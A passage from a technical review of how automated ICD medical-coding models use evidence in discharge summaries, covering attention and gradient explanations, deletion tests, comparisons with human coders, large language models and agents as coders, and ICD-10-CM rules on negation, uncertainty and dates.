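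A summary with many words deleted is also unlike the model's training data. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) raises this problem about explanation methods that alter the input. The unfamiliar text might lower a code's probability for no medical reason. But deleting most of a summary can also raise the probability by removing evidence against the code, for example if the test keeps "pulmonary embolism" and deletes the "no" before it. Deleting the same number of random words is a useful check because it shows how much the gaps alone affect the prediction.

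### What human coders mark

The passages that coders marked for Cheng and colleagues averaged 2.18 words in the inpatient charts and 1.96 words in the 52 charts where the coders tried to mark all the evidence.

These averages fit the idea that coding is mostly a search for phrases, but coders may have read more than they marked. Cheng and colleagues found that coders sometimes left out modifiers, marking only "effusions" in "bilateral pleural effusions". *The Anatomy of Evidence* describes a case in which a coder marked only the words "in the distant past" for a history of smoking, although the smoking itself is mentioned earlier in the sentence.

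The length of the evidence also depends on the instructions given to annotators. In *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) asked medical professionals to annotate 150 MIMIC-IV summaries and to include indirect evidence such as medications. The passages they marked average 5.4 words, with about 36 passages for every 15 codes. Even so, most of this evidence is no longer than a phrase or a short sentence.

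Coders often have several equally good passages to choose from. When two MDACE inpatient coders independently marked the same three charts, their agreement was only 0.53, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because they had marked the same evidence in different places. After they discussed their differences, agreement rose to 0.97.

Some conditions have much more varied wording than others. In MDACE, *The Anatomy of Evidence* found 133 passages for essential hypertension but only eight different wordings, such as "hypertension" and "HTN". For a history of nicotine dependence, 20 passages had 19 different wordings. For most codes, the evidence shares almost no words with the official description, which helps explain why Wiegreffe and colleagues' dictionary lookup did so badly. Even a model that relies on short phrases may therefore have a lot to learn about which phrases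 indicate each code.

In *Explainable ICD Coding via Entity Linking*, Barreiros, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could choose the right code from a marked passage and the text around it. They fine-tuned the model for this task and evaluated it on MDACE. It chose the exact code 64.9% of the time and the right three-character category 78.9% of the time, so many of its mistakes were wrong codes within the right category.

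Another version of the model processed the whole document and coded all the marked passages together. This raised accuracy from 63.4% to 66.9% on CodiEsp, a Spanish dataset, but lowered it from 64.9% to 57.1% on MDACE. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that MDACE's longer documents caused the drop. The wider context may therefore contain useful information that this model couldn't use in long documents.

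### Attention on punctuation

Most studies of coding models rank words by their attention weights, although researchers dispute whether those weights explain predictions. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) compared attention with other ways of ranking words in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*. Like Douglas and colleagues, they used PLM-CA, a model related to PLM-ICD. They trained it ten times with different random seeds.

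Attention often gave high weight to brackets, asterisks, line breaks and other tokens without letters or digits. Such tokens make up 32.2% of the text in the MDACE test set but only 5.8% of the evidence that human annotators marked. Training runs with more of these tokens among their five highest-ranked tended to produce explanations that matched the human evidence less well (correlation −0.89).

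Edin and colleagues suspect that the encoder stores information about other words in the vectors at these positions. Training doesn't penalise this, so the positions it uses can change from run to run. A highlighted comma's vector may therefore represent the disease named next to it, so the highlight doesn't mean that the model codes diseases from commas.

A gradient-based score avoids this problem by going back to the input. It measures how much a code's probability would change if the vector that enters the encoder for a word changed slightly. Edin and colleagues combined this score with attention in a method they call AttInGrad. For word i,

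score = aᵢ × ‖xᵢ ⊙ ∂p/∂xᵢ‖,

where aᵢ is the attention weight, xᵢ is the word's input vector and p is the probability of the code. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and the double bars give the length of the result. If a comma has an attention weight of 0.40 and a gradient score of 0.1, its AttInGrad score is 0.04. If "fibrillation" has a weight of 0.20 and a gradient score of 0.9, its score is 0.18, so it moves ahead of the comma.

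They then ran both deletion tests, replacing each deleted word piece with a placeholder token. They deleted or kept up to 100 top-ranked word pieces, step by step, and averaged the losses. The last column of the table shows how well each ranking matched the words that human coders had marked.

| Ranking | Probability lost when top words are deleted | Probability lost when only top words are kept | F1 against human evidence |
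|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3% | 92% | 0.4 |
| Attention | 82% | 29% | 36.6 |
| Gradient | 75% | 17% | 31.6 |
| AttInGrad | 86% | 22% | 41.5 |

The results in the random row address much of the objection about strange text. Deleting random words lowered the probability by only 3%, so gaps in the text alone can't explain a loss of 86%. Keeping only random words lowered it by 92%, so the model doesn't assign the codes to a nearly blank page by default.

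Given only the words that AttInGrad chose, the model kept 78% of the original probability on average. That average covers steps with at most 100 word pieces, and some had far fewer. One hundred word pieces are about 75 words, or 4% of an average MDACE document. This is some of the most direct evidence that a coding model usually needs very little text to predict any one code.

However, those words may come from different parts of the document. The placeholders keep every remaining word in its original position, so the model could still be adding up several mentions or combining facts from different pages. A minority of codes may also need much more text than the average.

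AttInGrad matches human evidence better than attention does, largely because it gives less weight to punctuation. When Edin and colleagues set the scores of all punctuation tokens to zero, attention's F1 rose from 36.5 to 40.2, close to AttInGrad's 41.5.

### Enough, but not always necessary

Li and colleagues ran similar tests on CAML, LAAT and PLM-ICD, using attention weights to choose the words. They measured the share of correct codes among a model's five highest-ranked predictions on the top-50 task and its eight highest-ranked predictions on the full-code task. When PLM-ICD received only the 200 tokens with the highest attention weights, 11% to 16% of the text, this share fell by 10% on the top-50 task and 25% on the full-code task.

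The larger loss on the full-code task could mean that less common codes need more context. But attention may also be worse at finding the right words for these codes, because the model has fewer examples to learn from. In that case, the test would have deleted short cues that the model was using.

Deleting the highlighted words gave different results. LAAT's performance generally fell the most. PLM-ICD's fell less, and on the MIMIC-III data it fell even less than CAML's. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes PLM-ICD better at extracting relevant information from the remaining text. That information might be another mention of the disease, or a drug that usually accompanies it. So a model can sometimes make a prediction without the highlighted words, even when those words are nearly enough on their own.

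Attention to punctuation may also contribute to small drops. If PLM-ICD attends to a comma because the comma's vector represents the disease beside it, deleting the comma leaves the disease name in the text. The model can re-encode the remaining text and reach the same prediction. A small drop in this test is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the whole document.

### What the word "and" can represent

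Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, examined highlighted words that seem irrelevant. In one summary, label attention highlighted "and" as relevant to the code for a wound infection after surgery, and they wanted to know what the model had represented at that position.

They trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each vector from PLM-ICD's encoder as a sum of a few learned features:

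x ≈ Σ fᵢhᵢ.

Each hᵢ is a fixed direction that stands for one feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature at this position. Most strengths are zero. To find out what a feature does, Wu and colleagues subtracted fᵢhᵢ from the vector and recorded which codes became less probable. The "and" had an active feature associated with wounds that fail to heal, presumably because the encoder had mixed in information from nearby words.

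They repeated this for other common words that attention had highlighted, such as conjunctions. For 91% of them, the highlighted code was among the ten codes most strongly linked to one of the active features. Random features succeeded 37% of the time, which makes the 91% less impressive. The test also links features to codes by their effect on predictions, so it shows that the vector at "and" influences the code, but it is weaker evidence of what the vector means.

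Wu and colleagues also compared deleting highlighted tokens with subtracting only their active features. Deleting the tokens lowered the probability of the most likely code by an average of 0.834 and changed the probabilities of all the other codes by a total of 2.64. The figures for subtracting the features were 0.837 and 2.57. Wu and colleagues present subtraction as more precise, but the difference is small.

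Removing the evidence for one code shifted the combined probabilities of other codes about three times as much as it shifted that code's own probability. Some of those codes probably share evidence with it. For instance, a mention of atrial fibrillation may also make a model more likely to predict the code for long-term use of blood thinners.

### How often models and coders choose the same words

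Douglas and colleagues compared the words AttInGrad highlighted for their full-text and phrase-list models with the human evidence in MDACE. For the phrase-list model, they extended each highlighted word to the whole phrase containing it, so "heart" became "heart failure with preserved ejection fraction". They looked only at codes that the model had predicted correctly and accepted a matching phrase anywhere in the document.

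| Model's evidence compared with the coder's | Full-text model | Phrase-list model |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| Longer, and includes it | 9.7% | 20.4% |
| Only part of it | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| No overlap | 5.4% | 7.4% |

Both models matched the human evidence exactly in about 65% of cases. When the phrase-list model's passage did not overlap with the human evidence, the model had usually highlighted a synonym or abbreviation. Douglas and colleagues judged only 6.8% of these non-overlapping passages insufficient for the code, or about 0.5% of all the passages in that column.

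The software automatically adds the rest of the phrase to the phrase-list model's evidence, so a word's presence in the explanation doesn't show that the model used it. The longer passages often look better than the coder's. For example, where the coder had marked "frozen shoulder", the model's evidence was "left frozen shoulder". The code depends on the side, but the model may not have used the word "left".

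These matches look much better than the F1 of 41.5 that Edin and colleagues report, mainly because they were scored more leniently. Edin and colleagues required the right position in the document and included codes that the model had missed. When Cheng and colleagues tested attention in a convolutional model, 40.1% of the highlighted words matched the human evidence in the same place. The figure rose to 66.5% when the same word elsewhere also counted, because many apparent mismatches were other mentions of the same thing.

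*The Anatomy of Evidence* applied AttInGrad to the models that Edin and colleagues had trained, and also counted missed codes. The best model's evidence shared at least one word with the coder's in about 80% of cases. Where the two shared no words, about half of the model's passages still meant the same as the coder's.

However, a shared word may not be enough for a coder. Cheng and colleagues examined 50 pieces of evidence from a model they had trained partly on human annotations. The model found 30 of 33 single-word passages exactly, but only 3 of 17 longer ones. In one case it highlighted "peptic" where the coder had marked "peptic ulcer disease". The model may rely only on "peptic", because that word rarely appears in a summary without "ulcer". Or it may have used all three words, with only one scoring high enough to be highlighted.

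The models in *The Anatomy of Evidence* were also more likely to have missed a code when AttInGrad highlighted few words for it, but the length of the human evidence made little difference. AttInGrad depends on the gradient of the code's probability, which shrinks as that probability approaches zero, so fewer words may score high enough to count as evidence for a very improbable code. The result therefore doesn't show that short cues are unreliable.

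### The evidence behind wrong predictions

Spurious cues are hard to detect in correct predictions, because the summary usually contains the proper evidence too. Douglas and colleagues therefore also sorted the evidence behind their 200 false positives into four groups.

| Evidence for the wrongly assigned code | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Relevant, and covers the code's full description | 45% |
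| Covers part of the description | 26.5% |
| Insufficient, often a drug or device associated with the code | 17% |
| Belongs to a related code that the model missed | 11.5% |

In 83% of these cases, the model had found text that was at least partly relevant to the code or to a closely related one. Some of the predictions in the first row may be right, since the answer keys are incomplete. Others may be wrong because they break a coding rule, such as the one against coding a symptom that a coded disease already explains.

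In the last row's cases, the model picked a code from the right ICD chapter, but not the right code. A model that relies only on a familiar phrase could make such mistakes. But the detail it missed may be right next to that phrase, so these cases don't show that the model needed more distant context.

The 17% with insufficient evidence are most like the levothyroxine example. This figure doesn't measure how often models rely on drugs or devices overall, because false positives exclude cases where that shortcut gives the right code.

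### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

As the dispute over attention showed, an explanation can be plausible to an expert without being faithful to how the model reached its prediction. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that a faithful explanation might also be useless to a coder, for example if it were a long list of the network's internal numbers.

Comparisons with MDACE measure plausibility, and deletion tests are an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The two kinds of test can rank methods differently. In the tests by Edin and colleagues, the gradient ranking did best when the model kept only the top-ranked words, but it matched human evidence less well than attention or AttInGrad. Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that extending highlights to whole phrases makes explanations more plausible without directly addressing whether they are faithful.

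Suppose a summary names hypothyroidism, but a model assigns the code because the summary mentions levothyroxine. An explanation that highlights "hypothyroidism" will satisfy a coder, but it hides which word the model relied on. Highlighting "levothyroxine" is less convincing but more useful, because it shows the coder that the model took a shortcut. Edin and colleagues argue that when a model relies on irrelevant features, its explanations can look plausible only by ignoring its actual reasoning. They warn that such explanations could persuade coders to accept wrong codes.

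Li and colleagues' results show how much the two properties can differ. They asked Gemini 2-Flash, a large language model, to find the text in a summary that supported a given code. Its passages matched the human evidence with an F1 of 37.3, compared with 8.8 for PLM-ICD's attention weights, but they don't show why PLM-ICD predicted that code.

The score of 8.8 also makes PLM-ICD look worse than it should, because it is based on 200 highlighted tokens. The annotators marked only about 13 words per code. If the 200 tokens were chosen separately for each code, even a ranking that included all 13 would have an F1 of just

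2·13 / (13 + 200) = 0.12.

With 50 tokens, on the top-50 task, PLM-ICD still scored only about 12, so the long highlights aren't the whole problem.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues tried to get both properties by training a simple model, a linear model on a bag of words, to imitate the more complex DR-CAML. DR-CAML is a version of CAML that also uses the codes' descriptions in training. The linear model learned to reproduce DR-CAML's probabilities without using the hospital's codes.

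The imitator predicted the hospital's codes with a micro AUC of 96.7, almost the same as DR-CAML's 97.2. Its micro F1 was much lower, at 32.6 compared with 53.6, partly because its outputs weren't proper probabilities. A classifier used in place of a physician labeled 65 of the imitator's 99 explanations as informative, compared with 48 of DR-CAML's.

The similar AUC suggests that adding up the contributions of individual words can reproduce much of DR-CAML's ranking of codes. It doesn't show that DR-CAML works this way. If levothyroxine and hypothyroidism nearly always appear together, a model that relies on the drug and a model that relies on the diagnosis will give almost the same outputs. Deleting one of the two words would show which one a model relies on.

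## Large language models as coders

Large language models such as Claude and GPT can process far more text at once than PLM-ICD or Longformer. The models that Yock and colleagues tested accept between 128,000 and a million word pieces, while a typical discharge summary has about 2,500. The whole summary therefore fits in one pass, and any word in it can in principle influence any other. This doesn't show that the models relate distant statements to one another when they assign codes. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from other medical tasks.

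### Writing out the codes

The simplest way to use a language model is to give it a summary and ask for the codes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?*, tried this with two small open models, then fine-tuned them on summaries paired with the hospital's codes. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several code lists for one summary and training makes those with a higher F1 more likely. The table gives micro F1 for the larger model, Qwen3-4B, and for PLM-ICD trained on the same data.

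| Model | MIMIC-III, top 50 | MIMIC-III, full | MIMIC-IV, top 50 | MIMIC-IV, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, best prompt | 18.2 | 5.7 | 11.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 45.8 | 73.0 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reinforcement learning | 73.6 | 56.5 | 73.6 | 58.6 |
| PLM-ICD | 68.1 | 59.7 | 73.5 | 59.6 |

Wang and colleagues point out that earlier reports that language models code poorly mostly tested prompting alone. Some of the failures in the first row are formatting errors, because the scoring ignored invalid codes and codes in the wrong part of the answer. Those scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the model can interpret a summary.

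After training, Qwen3-4B matched or beat PLM-ICD on the top 50 codes but stayed slightly behind on the full set. It did worse on rare codes, and its macro F1 on the full MIMIC-III task was 19.4, compared with 28.3 for PLM-ICD. PLM-ICD scores every code automatically, whereas a language model has to recall a code before it can write it. Although Qwen3-4B has about twelve times as many parameters and can relate any two words in the summary, it gained no clear advantage over a model that encodes small chunks. Either combining information from distant parts of the summary seldom improves scores on these benchmarks, or the training didn't teach the model to do it.

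A potential benefit of writing codes in sequence is that a language model can take account of the codes it has already written, whereas a classifier such as PLM-ICD decides on each code separately. For example, after writing I11.0 for hypertension with heart failure, the model can leave out the separate code for hypertension. Overall F1 doesn't show how often this happens.

Motzfeldt and colleagues found a much larger gap between writing codes and classifying. They fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters to write the top 50 codes, and it scored a micro F1 of only 40. When they replaced its output layer with label attention and retrained it, the score rose to 71, the same as PLM-ICD's. But the smaller of Wang and colleagues' models, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 69.4 by writing codes, on a different split of the data. Much of the gap that Motzfeldt and colleagues found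 may therefore come from how they trained the model.

Fine-tuning also helps larger models. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised a 70-billion-parameter Llama's F1 on exact ICD-10 codes from 18.0 to 70.4. However, the test notes were synthetic and may state diagnoses more plainly than real notes do.

### Following the coding manual

A model that writes codes from memory can produce codes that don't exist. Retrieval reduces this risk because software searches the official index for entries that resemble the text, and the model chooses among them. Motzfeldt and colleagues' system, Code Like Humans, combines retrieval with the steps a human coder follows.

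First, a language model copies out snippets that might justify a code, and a search program finds the ten most similar index entries for each snippet. The model then picks the entries that fit to produce a set of candidate codes. Next, it narrows these down using the full note and the official guidelines for the relevant ICD chapters. Finally, it checks the remaining codes against the note and the rules about which codes exclude each other.

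Motzfeldt and colleagues tested the system on the MDACE charts. In most runs, they limited it to the roughly 1,000 codes that occur there.

| System | Possible codes | Micro F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 1,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Llama 70B, prompted directly | 1,000 | 28 | 18 |
| Code Like Humans with the same Llama | 1,000 | 38 | 24 |
| Code Like Humans with Qwen3 235B | 1,000 | 43 | 28 |
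| Code Like Humans with the same Llama | 70,000 | 32 | 14 |

The four steps raised the same Llama model's micro F1 by ten points. With the largest model, the system scored lower than PLM-ICD on micro F1 and slightly higher on macro F1. PLM-ICD had the advantage of training on records from the same hospital, but it can't assign codes that are missing from its training data.

The system can use distant context in the last two steps, which receive the full note. But the first step looks for snippets, and a code whose evidence it misses is unlikely to be recovered later. With Qwen3, the first step's candidates included only 62% of the correct codes, and the final answer included 47%. The missed evidence was often short, such as "quit smoking", "Hx of CVA" (a past stroke) or the name of a blood thinner. These are mostly failures to find or interpret a local cue.

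Yock and colleagues compared this fixed sequence with an agent, a language model that decides what to look up next. The agent could search the alphabetical index and separate tables for drugs, tumours and external causes, and consult the code list and guidelines. The software rejected any code that had not come up in a search. The table gives micro F1 for three systems, all using Claude Opus 4.6.

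| Codes, by frequency in MIMIC-IV training data | Code Like Humans | Agent with tools | Same prompt, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, up to 100 | 56.0 | 35.4 | 18.2 |
| All kinds, 101 to 1,000 | 48.3 | 42.5 | 28.5 |
| All kinds, over 1,000 | 60.7 | 57.7 | 49.8 |
| Injury and external cause, up to 100 | 1.0 | 27.6 | 14.2 |
| Injury and external cause, 101 to 1,000 | 2.7 | 36.3 | 24.9 |
| Injury and external cause, over 1,000 | 1.3 | 28.0 | 5.0 |

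Yock and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores of Code Like Humans on injury codes to its fixed retrieval step, which doesn't bring up the matching codes for causes and places. An inability to understand the summaries can't be the cause, since the same language model does far better as an agent. The agent had similar retrieval failures. Its searches never returned between 66% and 86% of the injury and external-cause codes it missed, depending on the type. Many were the obligatory codes for the place of an accident.

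The agent also scored well below PLM-ICD's 43.5 on common injury codes, perhaps because PLM-ICD can learn from its training data when to add a place code.

One of the paper's examples does involve relating findings to one another. A patient with abdominal pain had a discharge diagnosis of "colitis vs. acute uncomplicated appendicitis". The agent looked up the guideline on uncertain diagnoses and coded both conditions. It left out the swollen lymph nodes and the raised white cell count because the inflammation explained them. It also coded sleep apnoea from the past history, though the hospital had not. This is a single chosen case, and the agent's stated reasons may not be what determined its answer.

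The adverse-effect code in the invented summary would be a harder test, because an agent would have to connect the rash to diltiazem before it could find the right entry in the drug table.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, which Yock and colleagues also tested, seem to be the newest models with published ICD coding scores. Both have successors, which may code better. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) tested some of these successors on a different task, an audit of reasoning over health records. Claude Opus 5 scored highest overall, at 0.70 out of 1.

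### Deciding from the first few lines

The most direct evidence that language models can neglect later information comes from emergency triage, the task of deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave six models conversations between a nurse and a patient and asked them to assign an urgency level from 1 to 5. A language model had generated the 425 conversations from real emergency records, and each was about 20 turns long. The first four turns contain the chief complaint, the patient's main reason for coming.

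The table shows agreement with the correct level on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Larger errors lower the score more. The last column is calculated from the changes the paper reports.

| Model | Complete structured record | First four turns | Whole conversation | Whole conversation without the first four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
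| Gemma-4 31B | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Qwen-3.5 27B | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.29 |

None of the models did noticeably better with the whole conversation than with its first four turns. Deleting stretches from the middle changed the final scores by only about 0.02. In the four open models, the probability of the correct level fell by a factor of roughly two to six as the conversation went on.

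A small drop after a deletion could mean that the deleted turns contained nothing useful. To check this, Srirag and colleagues let three clinicians and the models choose when to stop reading and make a decision. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians mostly waited for later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.30. The conversations therefore contained enough information, but the models failed to use it.

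But when the models had the rest of the conversation, removing the first four turns lowered most models' performance only slightly (last column), which complicates the idea that they depend on the chief complaint. The later turns often reveal the complaint, and the models could usually reconstruct something close to it from those turns alone, so other text could substitute for the deleted cue, as in coding.

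The same models did much better when they received the complete record in an organised form (first column), so they can use more than the chief complaint. A discharge summary is more like that record than like a conversation, because a doctor has already organised the facts. The triage result is a good reason to test coding models for the same weakness, but it doesn't show that they have it.

### Which half of the text matters

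A second study appears to show a similar reliance on the opening of a text. In *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) tested MedGemma, Google's medical language model, on yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts. The four-billion-parameter version answered 45.8% correctly with the full abstract and 34.5% with no abstract. Two ways of cutting the abstract in half gave 13.8% and 44.5%. They conclude that losing the first half is catastrophic, while losing the second half does little harm.

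Their own methods and results table contradict this conclusion. Both define the 13.8% condition as keeping the first half and the 44.5% condition as keeping the last. If those definitions are right, the model does much worse without the second half than without the first. In another test that supports this reading, the model scored 41.9% with only the concluding sentences and 28.9% with only the introductory ones.

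This would make sense, because the end of an abstract usually states the answer. The model would then do well whenever its input included the decisive sentence. The score of 13.8% is far below the 33% expected from random guessing, perhaps because the model often answered "maybe" when its input lacked the findings. Either way, the experiment provides little evidence about which parts of a discharge summary a coding model uses, because the support for a dozen or more codes is scattered through the document.

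### Finding a fact in a long record

Several studies have tested language models on much longer records, usually by asking questions about a patient. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), one Llama model's accuracy fell only from 96.4% on the shortest quarter of the records to 93.8% on the longest quarter, and some other models declined just as little. The longest record had almost 27,000 tokens. The patients and questions differed between the quarters, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length, but the results show that good models can find facts in long records.

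Other results are less encouraging. Basu (2026), in *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning*, found that a model given the full record scored only 6.7% on instructions whose evidence was in the middle, though the estimate is imprecise (interval 0 to 17%). *Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) tested four small models on synthetic patient histories and found that they generally answered better when given selected episodes, even when the evidence was from long ago.

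More text can also encourage unsupported answers. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) asked about facts that the patient's record didn't contain, so the right response was to say that the information was insufficient. Four models wrongly gave an answer in 1% to 12% of cases when given only the last visit, and in 9% to 30% when given the full history. The equivalent mistake in coding would be to assign a code for a diagnosis that nobody had documented.

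These tests mostly require finding one fact at a time. *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records* (Kaul, Kim et al., 2026) uses questions that require combining information, such as finding the most similar group of patients among 10 to 50 synthetic records. Performance declined as the input grew towards 256,000 tokens, and dividing the work among several model calls didn't solve the problem. But a discharge summary is about a hundredth of that length, so these failures may not carry over to coding.

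### Features that respond to full notes

Evidence from inside the models seems to support the opposite conclusion. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, studied 11 open models with sparse autoencoders, which Wu, Wu and Sun used to split PLM-ICD's vectors into features. They sorted MIMIC-IV summaries into 17 broad ICD-9 chapters by each patient's main diagnosis. For each chapter, they picked the ten features that best distinguished its summaries from the rest, then counted how many were active on other kinds of text. The table gives the range of averages across the five Qwen models.

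| Text given to the model | Active features out of ten |
|---|---|
| Full summary from the chapter | 10 |
| Diagnosis name alone, such as "acute myocardial infarction" | 2.0–2.7 |
| Title of the chapter | 1.3–2.9 |
| Full summary from a neighbouring chapter | 0.3–0.6 |
| Sentences about geography, sport or food | 0–0.02 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that the features respond to the clinical narrative and not just to an isolated disease name. The low count for neighbouring chapters suggests that the features are not simply reacting to length or medical language, because those summaries are also long medical texts. The 10 in the first row is not a finding, because the researchers chose the features for their response to full summaries.

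The results also don't show that the features combine information. Ten separate phrase detectors could produce the same pattern as a representation of the whole case. A summary about a heart attack may mention chest pain, a blood test for heart damage, a stent and several heart drugs. If each of the ten features detected one such phrase, most would be active on the summary and few on the words "acute myocardial infarction". Shuffling the summary's phrases would help distinguish these explanations, because simple phrase detectors would stay active.

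A second experiment tested whether such features affect what the model does. The researchers asked each model to choose the chapter of the main diagnosis from a list. They combined the features for the correct chapter into a single direction and added it to the model's internal vector just before the answer. This raised the probability of the correct answer by 4 to 8 percentage points in the Qwen models and by at most 2 points in the six Gemma models, two of which showed no clear gain. Random directions of the same size usually raised the probability less or lowered it.

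So the models can use this information when they choose a chapter. But the prompt printed in the paper pairs several chapter names with the wrong code ranges, which may have affected the answers. It lists circulatory diseases, for example, under the range for respiratory ones. Choosing a chapter is also much easier than assigning exact codes, and the summaries still contained the discharge diagnosis. An underactive thyroid after surgery and one of unspecified cause have different codes in the same chapter, so a model could have excellent features for all 17 chapters and still miss the statement that determines the exact code.

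### Which ablations work on prompted models

The ablation tests used on trained classifiers can be applied directly to large language models, since truncating the input, deleting phrases or shuffling sections does not require access to the model's weights. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) removed redundant text from patient records and found that performance on extracting information and predicting outcomes was maintained. As with the classifiers, this may only mean that the remaining text repeats the same facts.

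Researchers can't test a prompted model by retraining it without part of the document, because there is no task-specific training to repeat with that part removed. The model can't learn new substitutes for a deleted phrase, but it may already know many. A model that has learned from medical text that levothyroxine treats hypothyroidism can guess the diagnosis from the drug without ever seeing a coded summary. Researchers can still run retraining tests on models they fine-tune themselves, as Motzfeldt and colleagues did with label attention.

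Researchers also can't shrink the attention window of a closed model, but they can imitate the chunk experiments by sending each part of a summary to the model separately, combining the resulting codes, and comparing them with the codes from a single call with the whole summary. Both versions would cover the same text, but only the single call could connect the rash to diltiazem. With agents, researchers can also remove tools or instructions. When Yock and colleagues deleted the instruction to add external-cause codes, GPT-5.2's score on common injury codes fell from 32.2 to 9.1, while Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed about the same.

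All these tests need a comparison with edits that shouldn't affect the codes. When Sadanandan and Behzadan reordered the answer options in multiple-choice medical questions, MedGemma changed its answer 59% of the time on average. If a coding model is anywhere near as unstable, some of its codes will change after any edit, whether or not the deleted words were evidence.

Edits that change the correct code would be a better test of trained classifiers, and they can also test prompted models. If an experimenter replaces diltiazem with penicillin in the invented summary and changes the reason for giving it to match, a model that connects the drug to the rash should switch from T46.1X5A to T36.0X5A, the code for an adverse effect of penicillin.

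## When cues mislead, and what this means for trusting automated coding

Replacing diltiazem with penicillin in the invented summary changes a code even though the words about the rash stay the same. Ordinary records contain many phrases whose correct code depends on the surrounding words, the date or the kind of visit. The *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (CMS and NCHS, 2026), which the two federal agencies revise regularly, give the American rules for these cases.

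### What the coding rules require

Many of the coding rules suit a classifier that detects phrases. A doctor's statement that the patient has a condition is enough to justify the code, and the coder doesn't judge whether the test results support the diagnosis. If the record just says "appendicitis", the coder assigns a default code. If it mentions diabetes without giving the type, the default is type 2. In other cases, the name of the disease or drug is not enough to justify a code.

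| In the record | Correct coding | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| "Pneumonia ruled out" | No pneumonia code | The next two words |
| "Possible pneumonia", at the end of a hospital stay | Pneumonia | The setting, and when the doctor wrote it |
| "Possible pneumonia", after a clinic visit | Symptoms, such as a cough | The setting |
| "Possible COVID-19", at the end of a hospital stay | Symptoms, such as a cough | The disease |
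| Heart attack three weeks ago | I21.9, acute heart attack | The date |
| Heart attack ten years ago, healed | I25.2, old heart attack | The date |
| Mother had breast cancer | Z80.3, family history of breast cancer, if it affects present care | The word "mother", and the reason for the stay |
| Antiretroviral drugs to prevent HIV infection | Z29.81, preventive treatment for HIV | The reason for the prescription |
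| Hypertension, heart failure and chronic kidney disease | One code from category I13, plus codes for the type of heart failure and the stage of kidney disease | All three mentions |

The most surprising rule is that if a diagnosis is still uncertain when the patient leaves hospital, the coder records it as if it were established. "Pneumonia ruled out" gets no code, but "pneumonia, still to be ruled out" does. A detector that ignores the word "possible" therefore codes the final diagnosis correctly, but it also codes pneumonia that the doctor suspected on admission and later excluded. It also wrongly codes suspected cases of HIV, Zika, COVID-19 and some types of influenza, which coders record only if a doctor has confirmed them. For outpatients, coders generally record the symptoms instead of an uncertain diagnosis.

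To code a past illness, the coder often has to combine a diagnosis with a date or a treatment. A heart attack can keep its acute code for up to four weeks. The coder records a surgically removed cancer as current while treatment of the site continues, and as history once treatment is over and no sign of the disease remains. The record might list the operation under past history and the chemotherapy under medications. A pressure ulcer gets no code if it healed before admission, but if it healed during the stay, the coder records it at the stage it had on admission.

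Antiretroviral drugs are an even riskier cue than levothyroxine. They can accompany B20 (HIV disease), Z21 (HIV infection without symptoms) or Z29.81 (preventive treatment for someone who doesn't have HIV). Insulin is also ambiguous. Regular use justifies Z79.4 (long-term use of insulin), but temporary use to control a type 2 patient's blood sugar in hospital does not.

The rules for combined conditions partly support models that add up cues. If the ICD links two conditions with the word "with", the coder presumes that one caused the other unless the record clearly shows otherwise. So for some codes, two separate mentions are enough. For others, the doctor must state the connection, and that statement is often itself a local cue. For example, a patient on a ventilator who has pneumonia doesn't get J95.851, ventilator-associated pneumonia, unless the doctor calls it that. A model that adds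 up "ventilator" and "pneumonia" would wrongly assign the code, while one that looks for the full phrase would not.

### Tests of negation and uncertainty

Douglas and colleagues came closest to testing negation in coding. They left negated phrases in the model's input, and micro F1 barely changed. Two studies from 2026 examine negation and uncertainty more directly, but in other tasks.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction*, studied extraction rather than coding. They trained a transformer to find medical decisions in MIMIC-III discharge summaries, such as diagnoses, prescriptions and advice to the patient. A passage counted as found only if the model marked exactly the same words as the human annotators. The model found 40% of the passages with a negation and 49% of those without. It found 37% of the passages with hedging words and 48% of those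 without.

Both differences disappeared when Elgaar and Amiri took the type of decision into account. What did matter was the share of very common words such as "the" and "of". The model found 58% of the passages with the fewest common words and only 24% of those with the most. Within a type of decision, an increase of one standard deviation in this share multiplied the odds of finding a passage by

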